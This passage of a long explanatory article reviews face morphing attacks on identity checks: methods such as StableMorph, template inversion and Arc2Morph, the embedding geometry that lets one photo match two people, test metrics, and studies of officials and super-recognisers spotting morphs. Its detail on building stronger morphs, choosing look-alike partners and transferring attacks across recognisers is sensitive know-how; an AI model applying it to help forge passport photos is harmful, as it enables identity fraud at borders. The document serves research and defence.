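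Kabbani and colleagues' method, StableMorph, controls identity more directly. It adapts a general-purpose image generator to each of the two people and averages the two sets of adjustments. It also averages the two people's embeddings from a recogniser and uses the result to guide the generator. Both parts were necessary. The faces drifted too far from the two people without the adaptation, and when the embeddings were left out, the generator produced a kind of average face that barely reflected either person.

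StableMorph's pictures show the whole head and have none of the ghosting around the hair. Their sharpness averaged 96.5, about the same as the genuine portraits, and they scored 85 against 57 on a general measure of face-image quality. This matters because some online application systems automatically reject poor-quality photographs, which stops many cruder morphs whether or not anyone suspects them. StableMorph's images matched both people about as well as the older methods' images did. They did slightly worse on one collection, but on the other they held up much better as the number of recognisers increased.

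The generator still sometimes makes other kinds of mistakes, such as adding an accessory, putting a hand in front of the face, confusing the person's gender or giving the picture a painted look. An official would notice most of these, but each run produces a different picture, and the maker can discard the bad ones. According to Biometric Update, Kiran Raja, one of StableMorph's developers, told the May 2026 workshop that diffusion morphs are the hardest kind to detect.

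### Starting from the embedding

All these methods blend pictures, or codes for pictures, and hope that the embedding ends up in the right place. Template inversion reverses the order. It works out the desired embedding first and then generates a face that has it. ("Template" is another word for a stored embedding.)

Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, take the embeddings of A and B, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both of length 1, and calculate

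*x** = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) / ‖*x*₁ + *x*₂‖

This adds the embeddings entry by entry and scales the sum back to length 1. With the two-number embeddings from the earlier example, (0.8, 0.6) for A and (−0.6, 0.8) for B, the sum is (0.2, 1.4) and *x** is about (0.14, 0.99), which is equally close to both people.

A second network, the inverter, turns *x** into a picture. Its developers train it to reconstruct many faces from their embeddings. Colbois and colleagues tried one inverter that produces small, rather blurred pictures and another that passes the embedding to StyleGAN and produces large, realistic ones. The blurred pictures matched both people far more often. On one collection, when the recogniser under test was not the one used to make the morphs, 75% to 80% of the blurred pictures matched both people, compared with 16% to 28% of the realistic ones.

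The realistic morphs did poorly because the inverter is inexact and produces a face whose embedding is some way from *x**. In the later paper, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues correct this by adjusting the generator's input to bring the face's embedding closer to *x**. The improvement carried over to ArcFace, a recogniser not used in the process. Of the realistic morphs made with another recogniser, ElasticFace, 17% matched both people on ArcFace before the adjustment and 95% after it.

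The morphs made by this method seem to contain a real mixture of the two people's features. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues considered whether the morphs instead succeed through patterns that no person can see, as in a target-identity attack. The morphs' good transfer between face recognition models is evidence against this. The researchers also printed the morphs and scanned them again, which tends to destroy fine patterns. For the blurred morphs made with ElasticFace and tested on ArcFace, this lowered the success rate only from 94% to 92%.

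They also tested the printed and scanned morphs on a commercial recogniser whose workings they couldn't inspect. The middle column below gives the share of morphs that matched at least one test photograph of each person. The last column gives the average chance that a morph matches both people when one test photograph of each is chosen at random.

| Type of morph | Matched at least one photograph of each | Matched a random photograph of each |
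|---|---|---|
| Landmark, whole images averaged | 94% | 87% |
| Template inversion with a diffusion model | 91% | 83% |
| Template inversion, blurred pictures | 81–83% | 71–72% |
| MorDIFF | 82% | 70% |
| Landmark, inner face only | 77% | 64% |
| Template inversion with StyleGAN | 71–75% | 59–62% |
| MIPGAN | 73% | 60% |

The landmark method has the highest success rate, but that result is for the version that leaves ghost outlines around the head. Pasting the morphed face back into one person's original photograph lowers the rate by 17 percentage points.

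In template inversion, the embedding gives the inverter little guidance about expression, hair and background, because recognisers learn to ignore them. The inverter may draw a smile, a rounder face than either person has, or a background that a passport office would reject. The centre of the face mixes A and B well, but the rest may resemble neither. StyleGAN and other generators also leave faint statistical patterns from the way they enlarge an image, which software can detect even when the face looks natural.

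### Arc2Morph

*Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas and addresses unsuitable poses and backgrounds. It builds on Arc2Face, an existing diffusion model that produces photorealistic faces from ArcFace embeddings.

Arc2Face first translates an embedding into a richer internal description, in the format that the image generator uses for written prompts. Arc2Morph does this for both people and mixes the two descriptions, *x* and *y*, with the formula

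[ sin((1 − *α*)*θ*) *x* + sin(*αθ*) *y* ] / sin *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the descriptions and *α* is the weight given to the second person, normally 0.5. The formula follows an arc between the descriptions rather than a straight line. When both descriptions have length 1 and *α* is 0.5, it gives the same result as adding them and scaling the sum back to length 1. The generator then draws the face. A separate input controls pose and expression, and a final step supplies a plain background.

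Di Domenico and colleagues also tried mixing the embeddings themselves, as template inversion does, since embeddings exist to represent identity. This worked slightly worse than mixing the descriptions. On a standard summary of attack strength that runs from 0 to 1, mixing the descriptions along an arc and the best mix of embeddings both scored 0.98 on photographs of real people, but on artificial ones they scored 0.89 and 0.85 respectively. The researchers suggest that the richer description preserves finer details.

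In a test using photographs of 200 real people, 98.7% of Arc2Morph's images matched both contributors on all three commercial recognisers. The best of seven landmark methods reached 95.9%, and the other six reached 70% to 89%. However, the landmark collection mixes morphs weighted at 0.3 and 0.5. If all of Arc2Morph's images used its normal weight of 0.5, some of its lead comes from the weighting.

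The results on artificial people were less impressive. When the test used one photograph of each person, 97.6% of Arc2Morph's morphs matched both people on at least one recogniser, but only 63.6% did so on all three. Three of the six landmark methods did better, the best reaching 74%. With ten test photographs of each person, Arc2Morph's success rate was close to 100% in most conditions, but Arc2Face had also generated those photographs. Di Domenico and colleagues acknowledge that this gave their method an advantage.

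The most realistic test used six recognisers and pictures from real border gates, including gates at Lisbon and Athens airports. In that test, Arc2Morph outperformed both the landmark methods and the other generative methods. Generated morphs can therefore now match both people about as well as landmark morphs do, without the ghosting, which MorGAN and StyleGAN morphs could not do. Arc2Morph doesn't yet control lighting, exposure or gaze direction, so some of its pictures may still fail passport photo rules.

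### Why look-alikes make stronger morphs

All these methods work better if A and B resemble each other. Their landmarks need to move less and their colours differ less, so averaging leaves fewer faults. Their embeddings are also closer together, so a blend can stay close to both.

Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, measured the effect of pairing similar faces. They started with about 23,000 photographs of 3,337 people and used a recogniser to pair those with the most similar embeddings. The two people in a pair had to be of the same gender and ethnicity and within five years of each other in age. For comparison, they made random pairs under the same conditions, so that any difference would be due to facial resemblance. They repeated the pairing with four recognisers, morphed the pairs with three landmark methods and MIPGAN, and tested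 the morphs on six recognisers using other photographs of the same people.

With the strongest landmark method, 70–90% of morphs from look-alike pairs matched both people on at least four of the six recognisers, depending on the recogniser used to choose the pairs. About 47% of morphs from random pairs did so. When a morph had to match four photographs of each person, the rates fell to 17–47% for look-alikes and below 10% for random pairs.

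These figures probably understate what a determined pair could achieve. Kessler and colleagues morphed every pair they formed, including people whose best available partner was not very similar, and did no retouching. Two of the six recognisers also performed poorly, rejecting 32% and 78% of genuine users at the chosen threshold, so they rejected many morphs too. Most landmark morphs succeeded against the two commercial recognisers even when the pairing was random. Resemblance mattered more for MIPGAN morphs, which were weaker and, with these low-resolution photographs, rather blurred.

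Choosing a partner by embedding requires a recogniser, but not necessarily the one used at the border. Pairs chosen with publicly available recognisers also produced higher scores on the commercial ones.

### How production differs

At least one method blurs the distinction between the two kinds of doctored photograph. Colbois and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis that redraws A's photograph so that it still looks like A but has an embedding close to the midpoint between A and B. The result has the purpose of a morph but looks like a target-identity image. For most methods, the differences are clear.

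| | Target-identity image | Landmark morph | Generated morph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A photograph of A; a photograph or embedding of B | A photograph of each person | One or more photographs of each person; a trained image generator |
| Knowledge of the recogniser | Access to it, or to a surrogate | None | None for simple latent averaging; a surrogate for MIPGAN, StableMorph, template inversion and Arc2Morph |
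| What is optimised | Closeness to B's embedding, with little visible change to A's photograph | Nothing; the maker chooses the weights | In some methods, closeness to both people or to a midpoint embedding; in others, nothing |
| Typical traces | A faint pattern across the pixels; sometimes slightly shifted features | Ghosted hair, doubled edges, blur, or a seam around the inner face | Grain or blur in older methods; odd expressions, accessories or backgrounds; statistical patterns from the generator |

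## Why can one photograph match two people?

One photograph can match two people because a face recogniser has to tolerate the large differences between photographs of the same person. Developers train recognisers to give different people dissimilar embeddings, but the tolerance is often wide enough for a blended face's embedding to lie between those of two people and match both. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019) give this geometric explanation in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*.

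### The angles between faces

An embedding of length 1 is a point on a sphere, and the similarity score of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them at the sphere's centre. Identical embeddings score 1, embeddings 60 degrees apart score 0.5, and embeddings 90 degrees apart score 0. A score threshold therefore limits the angle. With a threshold of 0.4, a system accepts any two photographs whose embeddings are up to about 66 degrees apart.

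Andrews and colleagues measured these angles on three publicly available recognisers. Two photographs were typically about 90 degrees apart if they showed different people and 40 to 60 degrees apart if they showed the same person.

The embeddings of two strangers are usually about 90 degrees apart because they have many entries. The score is the sum of 128 or more products, and for two unrelated faces the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, the scores of strangers would have a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries. With 128 entries, that is about 0.09, or 5 degrees. The spread was somewhat wider for the three recognisers, but pairs of strangers much less than 90 degrees apart were still rare.

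Recognisers can use a loose standard for a match because a limit of 60 or 65 degrees accepts most genuine pairs and very few pairs of strangers. But those statistics describe photographs of real people, and someone making a morph can aim for a part of the sphere that a real person's photograph would hardly ever reach.

### The halfway point

Let *a* and *b* be the embeddings of A's and B's photographs, and *θ* the angle between them. A morph fails if it is too far from either person, so its maker wants an embedding *m* for which the larger of the two angles is as small as possible. Going from *a* to *b* by way of *m* can't be shorter than going directly. The two angles therefore add up to at least *θ*, and the larger one is at least *θ*/2. The point halfway along the direct route achieves that minimum:

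*m* = (*a* + *b*) / ‖*a* + *b*‖

Template inversion starts from the same formula. To find the morph's score against A, multiply *m* by *a* entry by entry and add up the products. Since *a* scores 1 with itself and cos *θ* with *b*, and the length of *a* + *b* is √(2 + 2 cos *θ*), the result is

(1 + cos *θ*) / √(2 + 2 cos *θ*) = √((1 + cos *θ*)/2) = cos(*θ*/2)

The score against B is the same. If *τ* is the largest angle that the system accepts, the halfway point matches both photographs when

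*τ* ≥ *θ*/2

If two strangers' face embeddings are 90 degrees apart, the point halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. Song and colleagues' threshold of 0.45 for ArcFace accepts angles up to 63 degrees, and the threshold of about 0.34 that Kim and colleagues give for many recognisers accepts angles up to 70 degrees, so a morph at the halfway point would match both people under either threshold. An operator could reject every such morph by lowering the maximum angle below 45 degrees, but on the recognisers that Andrews and colleagues measured, this would also reject a large share of genuine users.

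One photograph can match two look-alikes even more easily. If A and B are only 60 degrees apart, the halfway point is 30 degrees from each and has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with both.

### A worked example

Suppose A's photograph has the embedding (1, 0), B's has (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.4. The table compares four pictures A might submit.

| Submitted picture | Embedding | Score with A | Score with B | Matches |
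|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph of A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | A only |
| Equal morph | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | Both |
| Morph with 30% of B | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.92 | 0.39 | A only, narrowly |
| Target-identity image | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 0.995 | B only |

The third row assumes that mixing two pictures in a given proportion mixes their embeddings in the same proportion, which is only roughly true of real morphs.

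These scores use the same photographs of A and B that went into the doctored picture. At a gate, the system compares the doctored picture with a new photograph, which differs in light, expression and age. A third number in each embedding, which is zero for the pictures in the table, can stand for those differences. If B's live photograph scores 0.7 against B's own reference, its embedding could be (0, 0.7, 0.71). Its score against the equal morph is 0.71 × 0.7, or about 0.49, and B passes. If the live photograph scores only 0.5 against B's own reference, its score against the morph falls to about 0.35 and B fails.

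In that last case, B would still have passed with a genuine photograph, because 0.5 is above the threshold. An equal morph of two strangers lowers each person's score by about 30%, so here each person needs to score at least 0.57 against their own reference for the morph to work. The target-identity image barely lowers B's score, since a live photograph that scores 0.5 against B's reference scores about the same against the doctored picture. But this advantage disappears if the image doesn't transfer to the gate's recogniser.

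The example assumes that the differences in B's live photograph are unrelated to A. The score against the morph is higher if they happen to make B look more like A, and lower if less.

### Ideal morphs and real ones

Andrews and colleagues first calculated how often a perfect morph would succeed, without making any morphed pictures. They used two photographs of each person, one as the reference and one as the live picture, and paired people at random. For each pair, they found the midpoint between the two reference embeddings and compared it with the embeddings of the live pictures. They used thresholds that accepted one stranger in a thousand.

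With frontal portraits from a controlled collection, about 95% of the perfect morphs matched both people. With pictures from the web, which vary widely in pose and lighting, only about 40% did. The halfway points were close enough to the reference photographs in every condition, so the failures came from differences between reference and live pictures, as in the example. With web pictures, the recognisers also rejected 16% to 18% of genuine pairs, in which both pictures show the same person. A border check probably falls between the two conditions, since the passport photograph is posed but the gate picture is less so and may be taken years later.

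They then obtained actual pictures for 10,000 random pairs of people from the controlled collection, using three approaches. The first searched about 2.8 million photographs of real people for the face closest to both A and B. The second was ordinary landmark morphing. The third, an early form of template inversion, generated a face from the halfway embedding. The search and the inversion both used the recogniser SENet128. SENet256 is closely related to SENet128, but LtNet256 has a different structure and different training data. The table shows how many pictures matched both people, again at a false match rate of 0.1%.

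| Approach | SENet128 | SENet256 | LtNet256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest real face | 8.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Landmark morph | 37.2% | 44.0% | 66.4% |
| Face generated from the halfway embedding | 76.9% | 71.0% | 54.2% |

The poor results for real faces fit the geometry. Almost everyone's face is close to 90 degrees from both A and B, so a real person who matches two strangers is extremely rare. Andrews and colleagues estimate that the search would need about a billion photographs to find one half the time.

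None of the manufactured pictures reached the ideal 95%, although these were small, fairly crude images from 2019. LtNet256 was considerably more vulnerable to landmark morphs than the other two recognisers, even though all three performed about equally well on ordinary photographs. So an office can't tell from a recogniser's general accuracy how it will handle morphs.

The generated faces were less effective on LtNet256 but still succeeded more than half the time. Andrews and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the recognisers. If two photographs of the same person are unusually far apart on one recogniser, they tend to be far apart on the others too (correlations of 0.88 to 0.94). The agreement was weaker for photographs of different people (0.48 to 0.69). A face that really resembles both people on one recogniser is therefore likely to resemble both on another, so keeping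 the recogniser secret gives limited protection against morphs too.

A stricter threshold, at which the recognisers accepted only one stranger in 100,000, cut the success rate to between 4% and 20% for landmark morphs and between 4% and 11% for generated faces. At that threshold, the recognisers also rejected 39% to 50% of genuine pairs of web pictures. They would reject a smaller share of genuine pairs if the photographs were controlled, like those used for the morphs.

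### How testers measure success

Researchers call the share of morphs that match both people the mated morph presentation match rate, or MMPMR. Testers who have several live-style photographs of each person must decide how many have to match. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the options. If a morph matches 8 of 10 photographs of A and 5 of 10 photographs of B, one version of the MMPMR counts it as a success because each person has at least one match. This version suits a gate that allows several tries. Another version multiplies 0.8 by 0.5 and gives the morph a score of 0.4, the chance that both people pass on a single try. The stricter fully mated rate counts the morph as a failure because some photographs did not match.

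Each of these measures covers only one recogniser, but different borders use different systems. Ferrara and colleagues therefore proposed a table called Morphing Attack Potential, or MAP. The entry in row *r* and column *c* is the share of morphs that match each person in at least *r* attempts on at least *c* recognisers. Lower rows require more successful attempts, and columns further right require matches on more recognisers. By the formal definition, the *c* recognisers that match A need not be the same ones that match B.

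The table below shows some of their results for 5,748 carefully made morphs, using ten gate-style photographs of each person and four publicly available recognisers.

| Matches needed for each person | At least 1 recogniser | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 of 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

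The top left entry was 53.5% for equally weighted morphs and 25.8% for those weighted at 0.3, as expected from the worked example. Printing and scanning made little difference (40.5% for digital morphs and 39.1% for scanned ones).

The low figures on the right are misleading. Ferrara and colleagues avoided commercial recognisers so as not to expose weaknesses in real border gates. Three of the four recognisers they used instead rejected between 27% and 32% of genuine comparisons, and so rejected many morphs too. Kessler and colleagues had the same problem with two of their recognisers and allow for it with an additional measure, the relative morph match rate, which adds the false non-match rate to the MMPMR. A system can't improve its result on this measure just by rejecting more people overall.

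MAP is now part of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), which covers images of irises and fingers as well as faces. The standard defines a version of the morph detector's miss rate that counts only morphs from a chosen part of the MAP table. This prevents morphs that no gate would have accepted from improving a detector's score.

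Neither MMPMR nor MAP suits target-identity images. The image in the worked example would score zero on both because it doesn't match A, even though B could use it at every gate that uses that recogniser. A tester would have to report separately the share of images that match B and the share that still match A.

### How much stronger could morphs become?

*Worst-Case Morphs* (Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis, 2021) uses the halfway point as an upper limit on how well any morph can match two given photographs. Calculating this limit requires only the embeddings of genuine photographs, so a recogniser's operator can estimate how vulnerable the system is to morphs without making any.

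They tested 506 pairs of similar-looking people at a false match rate below 0.1%. They also used the hybrid method mentioned earlier, training a network to redraw A's photograph as a picture close to the limit. The table gives the MMPMR for each kind of morph. The higher figure in the last column is for pictures that Kelly and colleagues refined one by one.

| Recogniser | Landmark morphs | MIPGAN morphs | Halfway embedding, no picture | Pictures aimed at the halfway point |
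|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet (used to train the network) | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 63% | 65% | 100% | 34–43% |
| ArcFace | 85% | 66% | 100% | 48–61% |

All three recognisers would have accepted every halfway embedding, compared with the 95% that Andrews and colleagues calculated. The similarity of the paired people probably helped. But it is much harder to make a picture that reaches the halfway point on an unknown recogniser. The special pictures worked perfectly on the recogniser used to make them but did worse than landmark morphs on the other two. They look like A and must carry B's identity in details that people overlook, so it is not surprising that they transfer about as unreliably as target-identity images.

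In *Worst-Case Morphs using Wasserstein ALI and Improved MIPGAN*, Kelly, Nauta and colleagues (2023) made producing difficult morphs one of the goals of training the generator, whereas MIPGAN searches an already trained generator for a good morph. They tested the method on eight recognisers, seven of which were not used in training. On six of the eight, its morphs came closer to the limit than landmark or MIPGAN morphs did. The generator did not work well on photographs unlike those in its training data. Even so, better morphs than landmark morphs are clearly possible, and a recogniser that resists landmark morphs may still accept a better one.

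### Why greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem

Developers can make a recogniser more accurate by moving different people's embeddings further apart or by bringing each person's own embeddings closer together. Andrews and colleagues argue that moving people apart doesn't help against morphs. Two strangers' embeddings are already about 90 degrees apart, and training that enforces this more strictly only makes the halfway point more reliably 45 degrees from each.

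A recogniser that gives higher scores to photographs of the same person can also be more likely to accept a morph. Suppose a better recogniser raises B's typical live score against B's own reference from 0.5 to 0.9. In the worked example, B's score against the equal morph then rises from 0.35 to 0.64. Operators usually set the threshold using scores between strangers, which haven't changed, so the threshold stays at 0.4 and a morph that used to fail now passes.

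The same improvement could also help the operator reject morphs. If genuine users nearly always scored 0.9, the operator could raise the threshold to 0.8, which no morph of two people 90 degrees apart can reach. But the system would then lose its added tolerance for old or poor photographs, and morphs of close look-alikes could still pass. Andrews and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a clear gap between the scores of genuine pairs and ideal morphs, because a gap between genuine pairs and strangers isn't enough.

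In her doctoral research, *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Morphing*, Una Kelly concluded that the better a system distinguishes normal faces, the more vulnerable it is to morphs. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) found the same trend, most clearly between the recogniser FaceNet and the less accurate VGG-Face. But ArcFace was less vulnerable than FaceNet to one set of landmark morphs, with an MMPMR of 60% compared with 83%, even though it rejected far fewer genuine users than FaceNet in Ferrara and colleagues' test. The trend is clear when a test includes poor recognisers, but accuracy doesn't reliably predict which of the good ones are more vulnerable.

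NIST's measurements show the same pattern. Its *FATE MORPH* web page, with results updated in January 2026, plots each recogniser's MMPMR against its false non-match rate on ordinary photographs, with thresholds set to accept one stranger in 10,000. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) reports an earlier version of this comparison. Among the examples it highlights, one recogniser rejected fewer than 1% of genuine pairs and had an MMPMR of 24%, while another rejected 1.2% and had an MMPMR of 39%, so the more accurate of these two was also less vulnerable.

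Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, show that the US developer Rank One Computing, now called ROC, cut its false non-match rate from 28% in 2017 to below 0.2% in 2023. In May 2026, Ngan presented graphs for ROC and four other leading developers. Their errors on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved "little if at all", according to Biometric Update. This evidence shows that large gains in accuracy have done very little to reduce the danger from morphs, though it doesn't show that every gain increases it.

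Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna, who co-developed MAP, was slightly more optimistic at the same workshop. According to Biometric Update, she reported early findings that recognisers are becoming more resistant, though the attacks are also improving. The two accounts may differ because the researchers used different morphs and measures.

### Recognisers designed to resist morphs

The geometric argument assumes that a blended picture has an embedding near the halfway point, but developers can try to make the recogniser place it elsewhere. *TetraLoss* (2024) describes retraining an existing recogniser with morphs among its training pictures, so that it moves each morph's embedding away from those of both contributors. The halfway point still exists, but the embeddings of ordinary morphs should no longer be near it.

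Recognisers that resist morphs can also reject more genuine pairs. Ngan and colleagues tested one designed to resist morphs and found an MMPMR of only 4.8%, but it rejected 11.2% of genuine pairs, or about one in nine, which is too many for a busy airport gate. The two figures add up to 16%, compared with about 40% for the ordinary recogniser that had an MMPMR of 39%, so the resistance didn't come only from rejecting more people.

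Ngan of NIST told the 2026 workshop that the morphing problem "may naturally go away" if developers concentrate on telling twins apart. Twins' embeddings are close together, so a recogniser can separate them only if the embeddings of one person's photographs are even closer. Such a recogniser could use a much smaller angle as its limit for a match, and a halfway point 45 degrees from each person would be far outside that limit.

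## How much does each image look like the applicant?

Embeddings determine whether a machine accepts the photograph, but a person who checks it may have to judge whether it looks natural, whether it looks like A, and whether it looks like B. A target-identity image only has to look natural and look like A. A morph also has to look like B, so it loses some of its likeness to A.

Not every checker can judge all three. An official who receives a first application by post can judge only whether the photograph looks natural. An official handling a renewal can also judge the likeness to A, and a border guard may be judging the likeness to B.

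### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) argue in *Face morphing attacks* that people are experts only on familiar faces. Most people recognise their friends even in bad photographs and assume they are just as good with strangers. Photographs of one person can differ a great deal in lighting, expression, camera and age, and photographs of two people can look much alike. Someone who has seen a face many times has learned how it varies, but a guard meeting a traveller for the first time has to guess whether a difference comes from the picture or the person.

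*Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) reviews earlier research that found that comparing a live person with a photograph is as hard as comparing two photographs, and gets harder as the photograph ages. In one study it cites, passport officers did no better than untrained students.

Familiarity also changes how people see a blend. In early experiments with familiar faces, viewers saw a morph clearly as one person or the other, and their answer switched sharply as the proportions changed. This switch seems to depend on knowing both faces beforehand, and a passport official usually knows neither.

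### How often people accept a morph

Robertson, Kramer and Burton asked 28 students, who had not been told about morphs, to act as passport officers. Each student saw 49 pairs of pictures, a "traveller" beside a passport photograph, and decided whether the two matched. The passport photograph showed the traveller, a different person, or a blend of the two in one of five proportions.

In a face-to-face test by Kramer and colleagues, 47 students approached strangers on a university campus, showed them a passport-sized print and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" Each of the 1,410 strangers saw one picture, which was either a genuine photograph of the student, a morph blending the student equally with a similar-looking person, or a photograph of that other person. The table gives the share of pictures that people accepted in each test.

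| Picture shown | On screen (Robertson and colleagues) | In person (Kramer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph of the person | 91% | 83% |
| Equal morph | 68% | 49% |
| Photograph of the other person | 8% | 16% |

The morphs scored 23 percentage points lower than genuine photographs in the first test and 34 points lower in the second. That is roughly how much worse A does when somebody compares A with a picture that B can also use, rather than with a genuine photograph.

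Neither test included a target-identity image, but the same table gives a rough idea of how one would fare. If the alteration is too faint to see, a human viewer sees an ordinary photograph of A. A's chances of passing should then be close to those in the top row, and B's chances with a guard close to those in the bottom row. Because B would fail with a guard most of the time, target-identity images suit unattended gates, whereas a morph also has a fair chance with a guard.

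An uneven blend looks more like one person and less like the other. In the on-screen test, viewers accepted morphs containing 70% of the traveller about as often as genuine photographs. Acceptance fell significantly at 50% and again at 30%. Weighting a morph towards A therefore involves the same trade-off with human viewers as with recognisers.

Even morphs that blended two faces equally rarely resembled both people equally. For 19 pairs in the campus experiment, both people presented the same morph to different strangers, and they had equal success in only one pair. In most pairs, strangers accepted the morph noticeably more often from one person than from the other. Some students had their morph accepted every time and others never. Earlier research suggested that a blend looks more like whichever person has the more distinctive face. Kramer and colleagues found a weak tendency in that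 direction, but with so few pairs the result could have been due to chance.

The full scheme may require a morph to pass two human checks, one for each person. If it had a 49% chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, it would pass both about 24% of the time. A's check is often much easier to pass, because many offices never see A in person.

### Whether people notice the blending

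Judging that a photograph looks like someone is different from judging that it is genuine, and warnings about morphs affect the two judgements differently. In the campus experiment, only 15 of the 470 strangers who saw a morph spontaneously mentioned anything like computer manipulation, and another 14 said something about the face looked odd. After reading a sheet of tips, 64% of those shown a morph said it was a morph, but so did 36% of those shown a genuine photograph of the student.

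Warnings appeared much more effective in the earlier on-screen work. Robertson, Kramer and Burton repeated their test with 42 new participants. They told them about morphs, showed them examples and added "morph" as a third possible answer. These participants accepted 21% of equal morphs as a match, compared with 68% without a warning. Individual participants spotted between 14% and 100% of the equal morphs.

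*Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether training helps people spot morphs. Eighty visitors to a public workshop looked at sets of ten photographs, five of them morphs, and picked out those that seemed digitally manipulated. At first they found 48% of the morphs and wrongly picked about a quarter of the genuine photographs. Everyone then received advice to look for ghostly outlines and stray hair, and half also practised on 20 pairs with feedback. Those who received only the advice found 71% of the morphs, and those who also practised found 79%. Both groups wrongly picked 7% of the genuine photographs. Practice helped people who had started out badly, but the better half improved no more with it than with advice alone.

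Those morphs still had the faults that the advice described. Kramer and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 80 people and morphs retouched to remove visible faults. Neither the advice, which they rewrote to suit the new pictures, nor the practice improved performance. During practice, people chose the morph from a pair 51% of the time, compared with 89% in the earlier group. In a separate test with single photographs, 20 people who had read the advice were right 57% of the time, and 20 who had not were right 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

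The retouching is the most likely reason for the difference, but the wording of the question may be another. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) points out that participants were asked which images had been digitally manipulated in the first experiment, and which were face morphs in the second.

### Officials

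Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, recruited people who check identities for a living, mainly government employees, from more than 40 countries. In one test, 469 of them judged 400 pairs of photographs, one trusted and one suspect. In the other, 410 judged 180 single photographs. Accuracy here is the average of the share of morphs caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

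| Group | With a trusted photograph | Suspect photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID caseworkers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| All officials | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Students | 56.9% | Not tested |

With a trusted photograph, individual scores ranged from about 20% to 99.5%, and 26% of the caseworkers scored below 50%. The amount of training people had in face examination made no significant difference to their scores in this test, though most such training barely covers morphs.

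Officials also raised many false alarms. With a trusted photograph for comparison, they missed 39% of the unretouched digital morphs and wrongly flagged 37% of the genuine photographs. When they had only a single printed and scanned photograph, their false alarm rate reached 60%, which is too high for an office to act on their suspicions.

Retouching did not make the morphs harder for these officials to detect, and they missed 35% of the retouched digital ones. This is somewhat at odds with Kramer and colleagues' results, perhaps because the two teams' unretouched morphs differed. The example that Godage and colleagues print has faults around the irises and nose, which are easier to overlook than a second hairline.

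Practice may help, as average accuracy rose from 57.5% over the first 100 pairs to 69.5% over the last 100. The officials could see their scores along the way, but not which answers were wrong. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted or carried over to morphs made in another way.

People can score higher when the morphs are easier to spot or when they have experience with morphs. Nichols and colleagues list accuracies of 81% to 86% for a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, who developed MIPGAN. Some observers in that test had worked with morphs for a long time, and many of the images came from early generators, whose morphs people found easier to spot than landmark morphs.

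### People who are unusually good with faces

About 2% of people are super-recognisers, who remember and compare faces exceptionally well. Several police forces employ them to identify suspects in poor video footage. They might also be good at finding morphs, but that takes slightly different skills, since a person can compare two faces correctly without noticing that one is a blend.

In both studies led by Robertson, general skill at matching faces poorly predicted skill at spotting morphs. The clearest link was with one part of matching, the ability to notice that two similar photographs show different people. This ability correlated with morph detection at 0.36 in the 2017 study and at 0.40 among people in the 2018 study who received only advice. There was no significant link among those who also practised.

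*Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces?* (Busch, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which compared 89 super-recognisers with 92 people of ordinary ability. Participants saw a trusted photograph beside a suspect one for 15 seconds and decided whether the suspect one had been manipulated. Half of the 60 suspect photographs in the first round were manipulated, and a quarter in the second. The super-recognisers did better in both rounds. However, only about half of the manipulated pictures were morphs. The rest were retouched portraits or face swaps, in which one person's face replaces another's, so the overall advantage doesn't show how much better super-recognisers are at catching morphs.

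The final paper, Davis, Robertson and colleagues' *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* (2025), reports that face-matching skill, self-rated ability and response times together explained only a little over 20% of the differences in how well people detected manipulation. Co-author Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate said in Norwegian SciTech News' *Super-recognizers* (2025) that the best morphs are "almost impossible to detect" for both people and current algorithms. She suggested using super-recognisers mainly to improve the training of other staff.

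Ordinary staff can also help each other. *Improving face morph detection with the pairs training effect* (2023) found that people detected morphs more accurately in pairs, and that the weaker partner kept the benefit when later working alone.

All these skills help against a target-identity image only when someone compares the photograph with B. A super-recogniser at a border desk should be better than most guards at noticing that B is not the person pictured. The skills don't help at enrolment, because there the super-recogniser would compare A with a photograph of A and correctly conclude that the faces match.

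### Measuring likeness without people

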